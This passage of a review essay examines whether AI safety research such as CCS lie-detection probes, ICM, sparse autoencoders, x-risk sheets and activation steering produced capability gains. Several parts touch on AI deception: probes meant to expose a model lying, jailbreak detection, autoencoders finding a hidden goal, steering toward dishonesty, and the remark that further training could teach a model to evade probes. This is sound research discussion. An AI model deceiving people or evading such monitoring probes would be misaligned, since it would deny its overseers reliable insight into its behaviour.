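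He based this on his and Mazeika's earlier division of truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model is honest in this sense if it reports its beliefs as it internally represents them, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a model has 60% confidence that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it answers "Sydney, but I'm only 60% sure", it is honest. It is also calibrated if the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. Teaching it that the capital is Canberra would improve its accuracy. Hendrycks counted calibration and honesty as safety goals and accuracy as a capability goal.

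CCS fits this division awkwardly. It is meant to help with honesty, since a probe that disagrees with the model's output might expose a lie. But nobody has an independent record of a model's beliefs, so Burns and colleagues measured success by accuracy. Hendrycks's classification makes sense because the probe doesn't change the model. The test that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, which compares the model's general performance before and after, therefore shows no difference.

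The other commenter argued that AI systems' tendency to state falsehoods confidently was a major obstacle to many applications, including any deployment by Google. The interviewer had mentioned during the interview that Google was telling employees its system was too imperfect to release and could harm the company's reputation. Hendrycks answered that he did not equate capability with commercial value. He accepted that safer systems are more likely to be deployed and that this could make dangers arrive sooner, but he considered the effect very small compared with that of working directly on capabilities.

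They also disagreed about how to use such forecasts. The commenter proposed judging work by its safety progress minus X times the acceleration it causes. Under this rule, work that adds ten units of safety and one of capability is better than work that adds one unit of safety and no capability, as long as X is below nine. Hendrycks agreed that the balance is what ultimately matters, but wanted researchers to aim for minimal side effects in practice, because competition and motivated reasoning would distort their estimates.

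Hendrycks had been less categorical before the paper came out. In a forum post he co-wrote, which refers to a forthcoming paper on "true and false clusters inside models", he recommended honesty research partly because its side effects were easier to avoid. But he also warned that lie detection "could uncover hidden knowledge in models" and so might enable more advanced functions. He thought techniques that focus on a model's concept of truth, without querying its knowledge, might avoid this. CCS does both, since it looks for a truth direction and then uses it to answer questions.

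### Features other than truth

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss has no special connection to truth. For any property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe could achieve a loss of zero, the best possible score, by giving p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the property holds and the reverse when it does not.

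The proof shows that such probes exist, not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews, the probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance (50%), and many probes separated the two added words perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes mostly predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, Alice always misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the probes then gave her wrong answer for companies but still did well on other topics.

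Farquhar and colleagues concluded that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent. A standard statistical technique that looks for the direction of greatest variation and ignores consistency made similar predictions. Burns and colleagues had already reported 70.1% accuracy for a method of this kind, only about a point below CCS, so most of CCS's accuracy probably came from the contrast pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to an implicit assumption, which may be false, that knowledge is the most prominent difference left once step 3 has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No".

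A probe that may be tracking Alice's opinion is a poor lie detector and a poor way to get better answers from a model. CCS may therefore have had no capability side effect partly because it didn't work well enough for its safety purpose.

### Training on labels the model generates

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, pursued the same aim by a different route and got much better results. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), does not search hidden states. It searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained model, and then fine-tunes the model on them. The score for a set of labels is:

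U = α × Σ log P(label | its example, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the model can infer each label from the others. For instance, if honesty is labelled more harmless than lying, the model can infer that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. The labels would also be easy to predict if every example were labelled "true", so the second term penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem correct. The constant α balances the two terms.

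The search typically starts with eight random labels. At each step, the model labels an example given the other labeled examples, and the program resolves any contradictions. The program keeps the change if the score rises and occasionally if it falls, though less often as the search goes on. In a sample of 128 examples, each one took two to four steps on average.

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS and with fine-tuning on external labels, using Llama 3.1 models:

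| Task | CCS | ICM | External labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdsourced labels) |

The comparison with CCS is imperfect because ICM fine-tunes the model, while CCS only reads its hidden states. ICM was also tested on guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. It reached about 80% accuracy, as did training on correct labels, while five human annotators reached 60%. Wen and colleagues chose this task because models are much better at it than people, so training on human labels would limit the models' performance.

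They also tried the method on a commercial model. They had a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. Another reward model, built for Claude 4 Opus, scored this assistant about as highly on average as an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. The method therefore replaced human labels at this stage of training without making the assistant better overall.

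ICM fails when the wanted concept isn't prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing. This agrees with Farquhar and colleagues' finding about prominent features. ICM's success on TruthfulQA doesn't resolve their objection, because a model that imitates a well-informed person would produce the same correct labels as one that reports its own beliefs. The research has therefore made more measurable progress on accuracy than on honesty.

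### How much ICM owes to CCS

Wen and colleagues share the aim of the 2022 paper and cite it for the premise that pretrained models already represent truthfulness and correctness. They call its method, CCS, one of the most representative works on unsupervised elicitation and use it as a baseline. Collin Burns, joint first author of the 2022 paper, also co-wrote theirs.

ICM takes less of its technique from earlier work. It keeps the idea that contradictory statements can't both be true, but Wen and colleagues attribute most of its success to the other term, mutual predictability. They added that term because many features satisfy logical consistency, a problem Farquhar and colleagues had identified. Removing the consistency check made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search nearly always collapsed into useless labels without it.

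Wen and colleagues mention several concurrent studies that trained models without labels by making their answers less uncertain, mostly in maths and coding. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that covers ICM, debate between AI systems, and bootstrapping methods. The work it cites on bootstrapping goes back to 2013. It treats coherence as a form of regularization, a preference that keeps a model from overfitting a small number of labels. It introduces all these methods as ways to improve a model's accuracy without external supervision, and accuracy is the part of truthfulness that Hendrycks called a capability.

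### Whether the judgment has held

Hendrycks correctly forecast no capability side effects from the paper's own method, CCS. It left models unchanged and did worse than ordinary training with labels, and later researchers have mainly used it as a baseline or criticized it. But most papers have no large capability side effect, so one correct forecast of this kind is little evidence of skill.

The answer changes if the forecast covers the research programme. ICM makes models better at judging mathematics and choosing helpful answers, and its developers present it as a way to bring out abilities that people cannot supervise. By Hendrycks's own standard, what counts as safety work should depend on the latest results. In the same discussion, he wrote that if research on resisting deliberately misleading images became the best way to improve ordinary image recognition, safety researchers should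 move on to something else. Unsupervised elicitation had therefore become at least partly capability research by 2025, although CCS did not count as capability research in 2022.

The other commenter's argument about commercial value has had a mixed record. Google released a chatbot within months, even though such systems still stated falsehoods confidently, so this obstacle was less serious than he suggested, and CCS did not remove it. ICM could save companies money on human labels, but that is a different commercial benefit from the one he described.

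### The five questions applied to unsupervised elicitation

Hendrycks correctly forecast that the 2022 CCS paper would have no effect on capabilities, unless ICM counts as a consequence of that paper. His earlier warning about hidden knowledge came closer to predicting what ICM does. But he gave no probability or date, and the warning did not change his verdict on CCS, so it was at most partly correct as a forecast.

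CCS led to ICM through a shared problem, a shared researcher and published criticism of CCS. An author looking only for direct reuse of the CCS probe would have missed this connection.

The lag was two and a half years, from December 2022 to June 2025. When Hendrycks commented, the only evidence was the paper's own table.

ICM beat CCS by 10 to 28 percentage points on the three tasks, but scored about one point lower than using correct labels on the two tasks that had them. ICM therefore helps most where good labels are expensive or people can't provide them, and little where developers already have them.

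Some form of label-free training would very probably have appeared without the 2022 paper, given the concurrent work and the cost of human labels. The paper may have given Burns and his later colleagues a head start on this version, but nobody has estimated how long.

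## Superposition and sparse autoencoders, where large effects were forecast

Hendrycks expected no capability gains from the 2022 paper on finding what models know. People forecast gains as large as a tenfold cut in computing costs from another line of interpretability research, on superposition. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has neurons, the units that make up its layers. A feature is a property of the input that the network tracks, such as whether a text is in German.

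### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. One network had to fit five features into two numbers, which together describe a point on a plane. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, giving each its own direction in the plane, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

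To check for a feature, the network measures how far the point lies along that feature's direction. Neighbouring directions are only 72 degrees apart, so the readings affect each other. If feature 1 is present at strength 1, the reading for feature 2 is cos 72°, or 0.31, although feature 2 is absent:

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
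| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and set negative results to zero. This gives the right features when only feature 1 is present, and also when features 1 and 2 are. But when features 1 and 3 are present, it wrongly leaves only feature 2. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of disturbance "interference". If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together only about 8% of the time. The network can therefore store three additional features while making only occasional mistakes.

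Language models have much more room for features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Many of their features are also very rare. Elhage and colleagues used themselves as an example. Language models had learned about several of them, even though their names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens.

Superposition is a problem for safety research because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things is hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to list all of a model's features, which could help show that the model has no mechanism for deliberately deceiving people.

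### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, meaning the numbers it computes internally. It describes each activation x as a combination of a few features from a long list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first line computes a strength z_i for every feature, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. The second line rebuilds the activation from those strengths, using each feature's own direction in W_dec. Training adjusts all the W and b values. The loss penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation, x̂, and the total strength of the features, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) uses this form of the loss with λ at 0.005.

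Other designs limit the features more directly. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) gives each of its 16,384 features a learned threshold. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) keeps only the 50 or 100 strongest features for each activation. It has about 64,000 features for a model whose activations contain 4,096 numbers.

The pentagon also shows how an autoencoder can pick the wrong features. Suppose it has learned all five directions, each with length 1, and features 1 and 3 are present. It can rebuild the activation perfectly either by using both features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or by using only feature 2 at strength 0.62, for a penalty of 0.62λ. The second option has the lower loss, even though feature 2 is absent. Such coincidences should be rarer when a model has thousands of dimensions and its features seldom occur together, but a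 low loss still doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

### What people forecast in 2023

In April 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan wrote in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that a major breakthrough in understanding superposition could lead to architectures that need an order of magnitude less compute than transformers. In a footnote, they said they thought a sparse coding scheme was less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight that let researchers decode superposed features everywhere in a network. Sparse autoencoders, which became popular for language models only later that year, are a sparse coding scheme. The forecast of a tenfold saving was therefore mainly about such an insight, rather than the method in which the field then invested heavily.

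The contributor who warned of massive capability gains was referring to a higher level of understanding, enough for researchers to write a rival to GPT-2 by hand. The contributor argued that developers had found current architectures mostly by guesswork, and that there was little evidence these were near the limit of what the hardware and data allow.

In one post, Neel Nanda wrote that he would be "pretty surprised" if his work on grokking, the sudden late improvement of some small networks, were directly useful for capabilities. He thought a better understanding of superposition was well worth its capability side effects, which implies that he expected some. He also thought that using interpretability to assist RLHF would easily boost both capabilities and alignment.

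### Looking for a cheaper architecture

Elhage and colleagues had considered what superposition might mean for model design. A mixture-of-experts model can leave its German neurons idle when the text is French, so it can have more neurons for the same compute and might have less need for superposition. They did not think this changed the capabilities case for the design. If anything, they wrote, superposition might explain why mixtures of experts had helped less than people hoped. Developers have since adopted the design widely, including for the Nemotron and Qwen models, but researchers already knew it well in 2022, so its success is not evidence that superposition research had a side effect.

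Reviews of the field list few capability gains in this area. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives three examples of discoveries that had helped capabilities: scaling laws, induction heads and the logit lens, a way of reading a model's provisional prediction from its middle layers. None of these is about superposition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still says only that mechanistic understanding "could lead to" more efficient architectures. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but no signs that the techniques would become cheap enough for frontier models. None of the three names a frontier architecture that came from research on superposition, though a company that had developed one might not disclose it.

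Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, made a more direct connection between superposition and efficiency. They modified Elhage and colleagues' toy model to explain why larger language models make better predictions. If a network packs many more directions than it has room for into m dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√m. The resulting error depends on the square of the overlap, so it should fall as 1/m. They compared this prediction with the measured losses of four families of language models:

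L = C / m^α + L₀

Here m is the model's width (the number of dimensions in its activations), and L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on size. The best fit was α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. At that value, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on size. But in an earlier series of models that Liu and colleagues analysed, the number of parameters grew as m^2.52, so doubling the width took almost six times as many parameters.

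Liu and colleagues concluded that this kind of scaling is becoming inefficient and suggested that encouraging superposition could allow smaller models to match larger ones. In their toy model, they increased superposition by changing how training treats the size of the weights, and the models with more superposition had lower losses. In language models, they only measured the superposition that was already there. They thought nGPT, an architecture that trains faster than usual, does something similar to their toy model, but other researchers had designed nGPT before they made this comparison.

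Liu and colleagues' proposal also fits poorly with the benefits that Hobbhahn and Chan imagined. In one of Hobbhahn and Chan's 2023 scenarios, a breakthrough on superposition would make transformers both easier to interpret and cheaper. Liu and colleagues propose making them cheaper by increasing superposition, which would probably make them harder to interpret.

### Google DeepMind's tests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well sparse autoencoders did on the practical safety task of recognising harmful requests to a chatbot. Some of these requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The test included jailbreaks that had not appeared in training, as well as harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful prompt in capital letters.

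They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which learns a weighted sum of the model's activations from labelled examples. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

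Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe built from a few meaningful features should have been less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. After this result and poor results elsewhere, they decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They did not abandon the method, but suspected the field had invested too much in it.

Other tests gave results similar to those of the Google DeepMind study. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods performed about as well as autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had initially looked promising. This work is not fully independent of the DeepMind study, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three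 of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of these features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

Sparse autoencoders seem more useful when researchers do not know what to look for. They helped Smith and colleagues notice that harmful and harmless prompts in their training data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue more generally in *Position* that the method may be weak at acting on known concepts but powerful for discovering unknown ones. Google DeepMind reached a similar view, citing other teams' use of autoencoders to uncover a hidden goal in a model.

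By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had stopped focusing on completely reverse-engineering networks, which it described as still far out of reach. It instead chose practical safety problems and used the simplest methods that worked. The condition the contributor set in 2023, enough understanding to write a language model by hand, was therefore far from met.

### Using interpretability in training

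Some capability gains have nevertheless appeared. Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, used sparse autoencoders to organise the mathematics problems for training a model by reinforcement learning. They recorded which features each problem activated and estimated how training on it would change them. They then dropped problems that would teach much the same thing as others, and sorted the rest into ten groups by the features they activated. Each training batch came mainly from one group, and the problems became harder over time.

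The method used about 43% of the available problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and the average number of training steps needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. The best competing method for the smaller model ordered problems by labelled difficulty, and the best one for the larger model chose problems using the model's activations without a sparse autoencoder.

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Steps, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 7B model | Steps, 7B model |
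|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.5% | 537 | 60.0% | 313 |
| Most accurate competing method | 50.6% | 463 | 61.4% | 250 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 52.6% | 310 | 61.9% | 223 |

These gains in general capabilities are real but much smaller than forecast. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 42% fewer steps in one late stage of training, a reduction of about 1.7-fold. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the reduction was 1.4-fold compared with ordinary training and only 1.1-fold compared with the best alternative. Jing and colleagues tested only mathematics, and the larger model is still small by the standards of 2026.

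The interpretability company Goodfire used a different technique to produce rewards. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims. A larger model with web search can check each claim, but this is expensive, so they trained probes on Gemma's activations to imitate the larger model's judgments. When the probes flag a claim as probably false, Gemma must keep, retract or correct it, and other probes reward good retractions and corrections. Computing these rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the larger model.

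The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but it also monitored Gemma during writing, generated 32 possible responses to each suspicious claim and inserted the best one into the text. Without this help, the trained model made only 10% fewer false claims. Its scores on ordinary tests barely changed, rising from 72.3% to 73.0% in grade-school maths and falling from 69.2% to 67.2% on a broad test of knowledge.

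The possible capability side effect lies less in Gemma itself than in the rewards, which take little compute. Prasad and colleagues suggest using them for other behaviour that is hard to check automatically, including making a model's reasoning shorter without reducing its performance. In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan thought that techniques for detecting things inside a model, such as probing, seemed less risky than foundational insights. This result qualifies that judgment, because Goodfire turned probing into a training method. The method didn't use sparse autoencoders, so research on superposition deserves little of the credit.

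Nanda had wondered whether training of this kind would break the interpretability techniques. But Goodfire's probes still worked on the trained model, perhaps because the rewards came from a frozen copy of the original. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training could teach a model to evade the probes.

*Qwen-Scope* provides sparse autoencoders for seven of Alibaba's models and describes several uses in training. In fine-tuning, an additional loss suppresses features for a particular language, so that a model is less likely to slip into Chinese while answering in English. In reinforcement learning, the researchers strengthen features associated with repetition to produce examples of endless repetition, which the model then learns to avoid. Both uses fix specific faults, but in April 2026 Alibaba Cloud presented interpretability as a possible core engine of model development. That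 was written to promote a product, but it shows that a leading developer now sees these tools as a way to improve its models.

### The grokking forecast

Grokking happens when a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns to answer new ones correctly. Nanda had worked out how a small network learns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2.

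There was good reason to expect little direct use. Grokking experiments typically train a small network on the same few examples thousands of times, whereas developers pretrain language models on enormous amounts of text and repeat most of it only a few times, if at all. A method that speeds up grokking therefore may not help with pretraining.

It is still unknown whether grokking research has since sped up a large training run. A developer could refute Nanda only by reporting that a technique from this research reduced the computing needed to reach a given quality. Developers disclose little about their largest runs, so the lack of such a report would only weakly support him. He also said "directly", so a later method that borrowed a general idea about how networks learn would not clearly prove him wrong.

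### Why the large gains have not appeared

Superposition may never have limited models' performance. Elhage and colleagues argued that networks benefit from it because it effectively makes them bigger. It arises in ordinary training, and mixture-of-experts models already save computing because most features are rarely needed. If superposition wasn't a limit, the forecast of a tenfold saving was wrong, because developers would gain little from understanding it better. But Liu and colleagues' results suggest that developers could still get more benefit from superposition.

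There is stronger evidence that the research is not yet good enough to help with either safety or capabilities. Sparse autoencoders performed worse than simple probes on a safety task, and most of the tested designs missed nearly all the known features in artificial data. Hobbhahn and Chan expected usefulness for capabilities to rise and fall with usefulness for alignment, and here both have been modest. Even in November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) described it as unclear whether current methods could deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss.

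It may also be too early to judge the forecasts about superposition, which were only three years and eight months old in December 2026. RLHF took almost five years to get from the 2017 paper to InstructGPT. The first measured gains in training are recent, and tools such as Qwen-Scope make further attempts easier.

For now, weak methods seem the best explanation for why the forecast tenfold saving has not appeared. That saving depended on a major breakthrough, and neither sparse autoencoders nor the scaling theory amounts to one. Researchers cannot test the forecast until they have a method that clearly works, such as one that recovers most of the known features in artificial data and beats linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. If developers have such a method for several years and still cannot build much cheaper models, the forecast was wrong. Cheaper models soon after the method arrived would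 mean that weak methods had been the obstacle.

If the lag is long, existing methods would instead produce larger gains as developers learned to use them. One could test this by repeating Jing and colleagues' experiment on a much larger model, again comparing their method with the best alternative. Their own results show no sign of such growth, since the method's advantage in accuracy fell from 2.0 points on the smaller model to 0.5 on the larger one. But they trained the larger model with a plan made using smaller models, so this comparison is not conclusive. Developers could test Liu and colleagues' idea separately by training language models of equal size with more and less superposition and comparing the computing needed to reach the same loss.

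### The five questions applied to superposition

The tenfold saving that Hobbhahn and Chan suggested counts as a false alarm for the period up to December 2026, although they wrote only that a breakthrough could lead to it. Their footnote about sparse coding has held up well. Nanda was right that interpretability could assist reinforcement learning, but "easily" was too optimistic, because the gains took three years to appear and were small. The warning about massive gains from deep understanding is still untested.

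The forecasters expected an insight to lead directly to a new architecture. The gains so far have instead come from tools that help developers select training data, compute rewards and correct faults.

Jing and colleagues' results appeared in May 2026, three years and eight months after *Toy Models of Superposition*. The lag for a new architecture cannot be measured yet.

The largest measured effect on general capabilities was in one small model learning mathematics, where accuracy rose by about three percentage points and training took 1.7 times fewer steps.

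Much of this progress would probably have come anyway. The competing methods in Jing and colleagues' experiment achieved part of the gain without sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders come from research on sparse coding, some of it from the 1990s, so a group with no safety motive could have applied them to language models.

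## Risk statements and benchmark tests made at publication

Hobbhahn, Chan and Nanda published their forecasts about superposition in forum posts, and most of the forecasts were about a whole field. Some safety papers contain forecasts about their own results, which makes the forecasts easier to check. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a standard form for such forecasts, called the x-risk sheet. X-risk is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.

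### The questions on the sheet

The sheet has fifteen questions. The first eight are mainly about how the research would reduce existential risk, and the last invites clarifications. Questions 9 to 14 cover the balance between safety and capabilities. Authors answer questions 9 and 10 in writing, and tick a box for each of the other four if the answer is yes:

| Question | What authors must answer | Reason for the question |
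|---|---|---|
| 9. Overview | How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | The simplest case is that it improves safety and has no appreciable capability side effect. |
| 10. Red teaming | How could it hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks? | Authors should look for drawbacks in their own work. |
| 11. General tasks | Does it advance tasks that capability researchers usually work on? | A tick suggests a clear side effect, though it is not decisive. |
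| 12. General goals | Does it help with any item on a long list that includes reasoning, planning, efficiency and following clear instructions? | Same as for question 11. |
| 13. General aptitude | In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill? | A skill that goes with human intelligence may also go with general capability in AI. |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Does it advance safety along with other capabilities, or as a result of them? | A tick suggests a relatively large side effect, which safety research can usually avoid. |

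Question 8 conflicts with some of these. Authors tick it if their approach strongly trades off against general capabilities or economic value, because companies under competitive pressure are unlikely to adopt such a method unless regulation requires it. Authors therefore tick question 8 for a method that makes models much worse, and questions 11 and 12 for one that makes them better. To leave every box unticked, they need a method that keeps general performance roughly unchanged.

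The answers are weak forecasts for two reasons. Authors never have to give a probability, a date or an effect size, so events can rarely prove the answers wrong. Question 10 also covers both faster capability progress and the onset of existential risk, so authors can answer it by describing a danger that involves no capability gain.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in example sheets for five published papers, two of which they had co-written. They had the benefit of hindsight, but some of their answers are concrete enough for a reader to check a few years later. For a paper on moral behaviour in text adventure games, they reported that the team had modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently, which helps capabilities research. They judged the effect small because other tools gave similar speed-ups. For a paper on detecting unusual inputs, they named a possible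 use in active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples it learns from next.

### Four papers and their forecasts

Four other papers include a completed sheet for their own new work. The most specific forecast is in *The Expertise Problem*, where Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied RLHF with several raters who are reliable on different subjects. Choosing the rater with the most relevant expertise raised a simulated walker's average reward from 259 to 890. They wrote that reward models had already brought remarkable improvements in language models, and warned that better ones might lead to further gains. They also thought reward modelling could reduce the expertise needed to train a system, which would allow more people to train one for antisocial purposes.

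Companies did go on to improve chatbots with reward models, as the paper described. But InstructGPT had already demonstrated this, and the forecast covers reward modelling as a whole. The paper's own method would have needed further work before it could be used with real raters, because the program was given each simulated rater's level of expertise. The paper could be credited with a side effect only if a language model's developers had drawn on it to choose raters by expertise.

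Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for mistakes in answers that people cannot grade directly. To be consistent, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Under question 9 they wrote, "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." They conceded that later attempts to make models pass such checks might improve capabilities, but said this was true of all research on evaluation.

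Something similar happened with ICM, the label-free training method, which penalises contradictions between labels and makes models more accurate. But ICM took that idea from CCS, and most of its success came from the other term in its objective. The forecast by Fluri and colleagues is also difficult to judge because they may have had ideas for improving capabilities and removed them from the sheet. Those ideas would have been the most useful part to compare with later events.

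*A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023) argues that AI systems must fit the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world all at once, and uses content moderation on social media as its example. It proposes no technique. Hou and Green wrote that their framework would hasten AI only as "any comprehensive model of society" might, by helping people think about how technology fits into society. They ticked question 14 without explaining why, and no later event could show whether their assessment was right.

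The fourth sheet is in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on reading and changing what a model represents internally. Two of its co-authors, Mazeika and Hendrycks (the last author), had designed the sheet.

| Paper | Forecast | Concrete path to a capability gain? | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniels-Koch and Freedman | Better reward modelling "may lead to further capabilities gains" | Yes | Right about reward modelling, but no clear test for the paper itself |
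| Fluri and colleagues | Future work on passing the checks might improve capabilities | No, the same answer would fit any evaluation | A related idea helped ICM, which drew on other work |
| Hou and Green | Better thinking about technology in society | No | Too vague to judge |
| Zou and colleagues | "not improving general capabilities in any broad way" | No, they named only a race between developers | Researchers used similar methods to improve reasoning |

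Only one of the four sheets names a concrete path. Four sheets are far too few to estimate how well authors forecast, and these authors are unlikely to be typical, since they chose to fill in a long questionnaire about existential risk. They were also judging their own work and had an interest in presenting it as good for safety.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, ran a larger experiment in 2020 by requiring a statement of broader impact in every paper. It replaced the statement with a checklist the next year. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed a sample of the statements and found that they varied in how specific and certain they were. The consequences discussed included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. An author can name such a harm precisely and still not forecast any gain in general capabilities. The OpenAI paper on summarisation, which appeared at that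 conference, did both in its statement, listing dialogue as a possible application and warning of job losses.

### How activation steering works

Zou and colleagues' forecast is the best of the four to examine closely because later researchers tested the kind of gain it ruled out. The central technique is activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations while it generates text. This changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights, the numbers set during training.

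To find a direction for honesty, researchers can run the same statements through a model twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once a dishonest one. They record the activations each time and subtract the second set from the first. In the simplest version, they average these differences over many statements:

c = average of [H(honest prompt) − H(dishonest prompt)]

h′ = h + α × c

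H is the activation at a chosen layer, c is the steering vector and α sets its strength. Suppose the activations had only three numbers, and the honest and dishonest prompts gave averages of (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The vector would be the difference, (0.6, −0.1, 0). The third number is 0 because it is the same in both averages, perhaps because it represents the topic. With α at 0.5, an activation of (0.1, 0.4, 0.9) would become (0.4, 0.35, 0.9). A negative α steers the model toward dishonesty, and a very large α tends to produce nonsense.

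Zou and colleagues mostly used the direction in which the differences vary most, rather than the average difference. They also tried computing a new vector for every input, which worked better but required extra runs of the model. To avoid those runs, they trained a small addition to the model's weights to produce a similar effect.

The researchers could use such directions to read a model's activations as well as to steer them. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, three Llama 2 chat models averaged 32% when scored in the usual way. When the researchers chose the answer whose activations aligned most strongly with the direction for truth, the average rose to between 57% and 61%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. Reading activations this way also matched or beat ordinary prompting with examples on benchmarks of science, common sense and reading comprehension.

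In their answer to question 9, they argued that steering nudges the behaviour of a fixed model, so it does not broadly improve the model's general capabilities. But users get the output of the model and the steering together, and if the combination solves more problems, it is more capable in practice. In their answer to question 10, they said that people might worry less about AI being deceptive and race harder to build it. They did not mention that someone could use the method for finding an honesty direction to look for a direction for good reasoning.

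### Steering models towards better reasoning

Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, kept the procedure but replaced the honest and dishonest prompts with examples of successful reasoning and a contrasting set, which in one case was strings of 75 random characters. Steering improved Mistral 7B's accuracy on simple deductions and grade-school maths, and a vector from the deduction task helped almost as much with maths as one made from maths problems. However, the improvement was erratic, and they reported accuracy at many steering strengths, so the best result may be partly due to chance.

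Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, measured larger gains. Their vector is the average difference between a model's activations after long solutions, which include planning and checking, and after ordinary ones. They added it to the first token, and also injected stored activations from similar questions in the same subject. The example solutions came from a DeepSeek reasoning model. They compared this with ordinary step-by-step prompting and with supervised fine-tuning:

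| Model and test | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, average of three maths tests | 44.5% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
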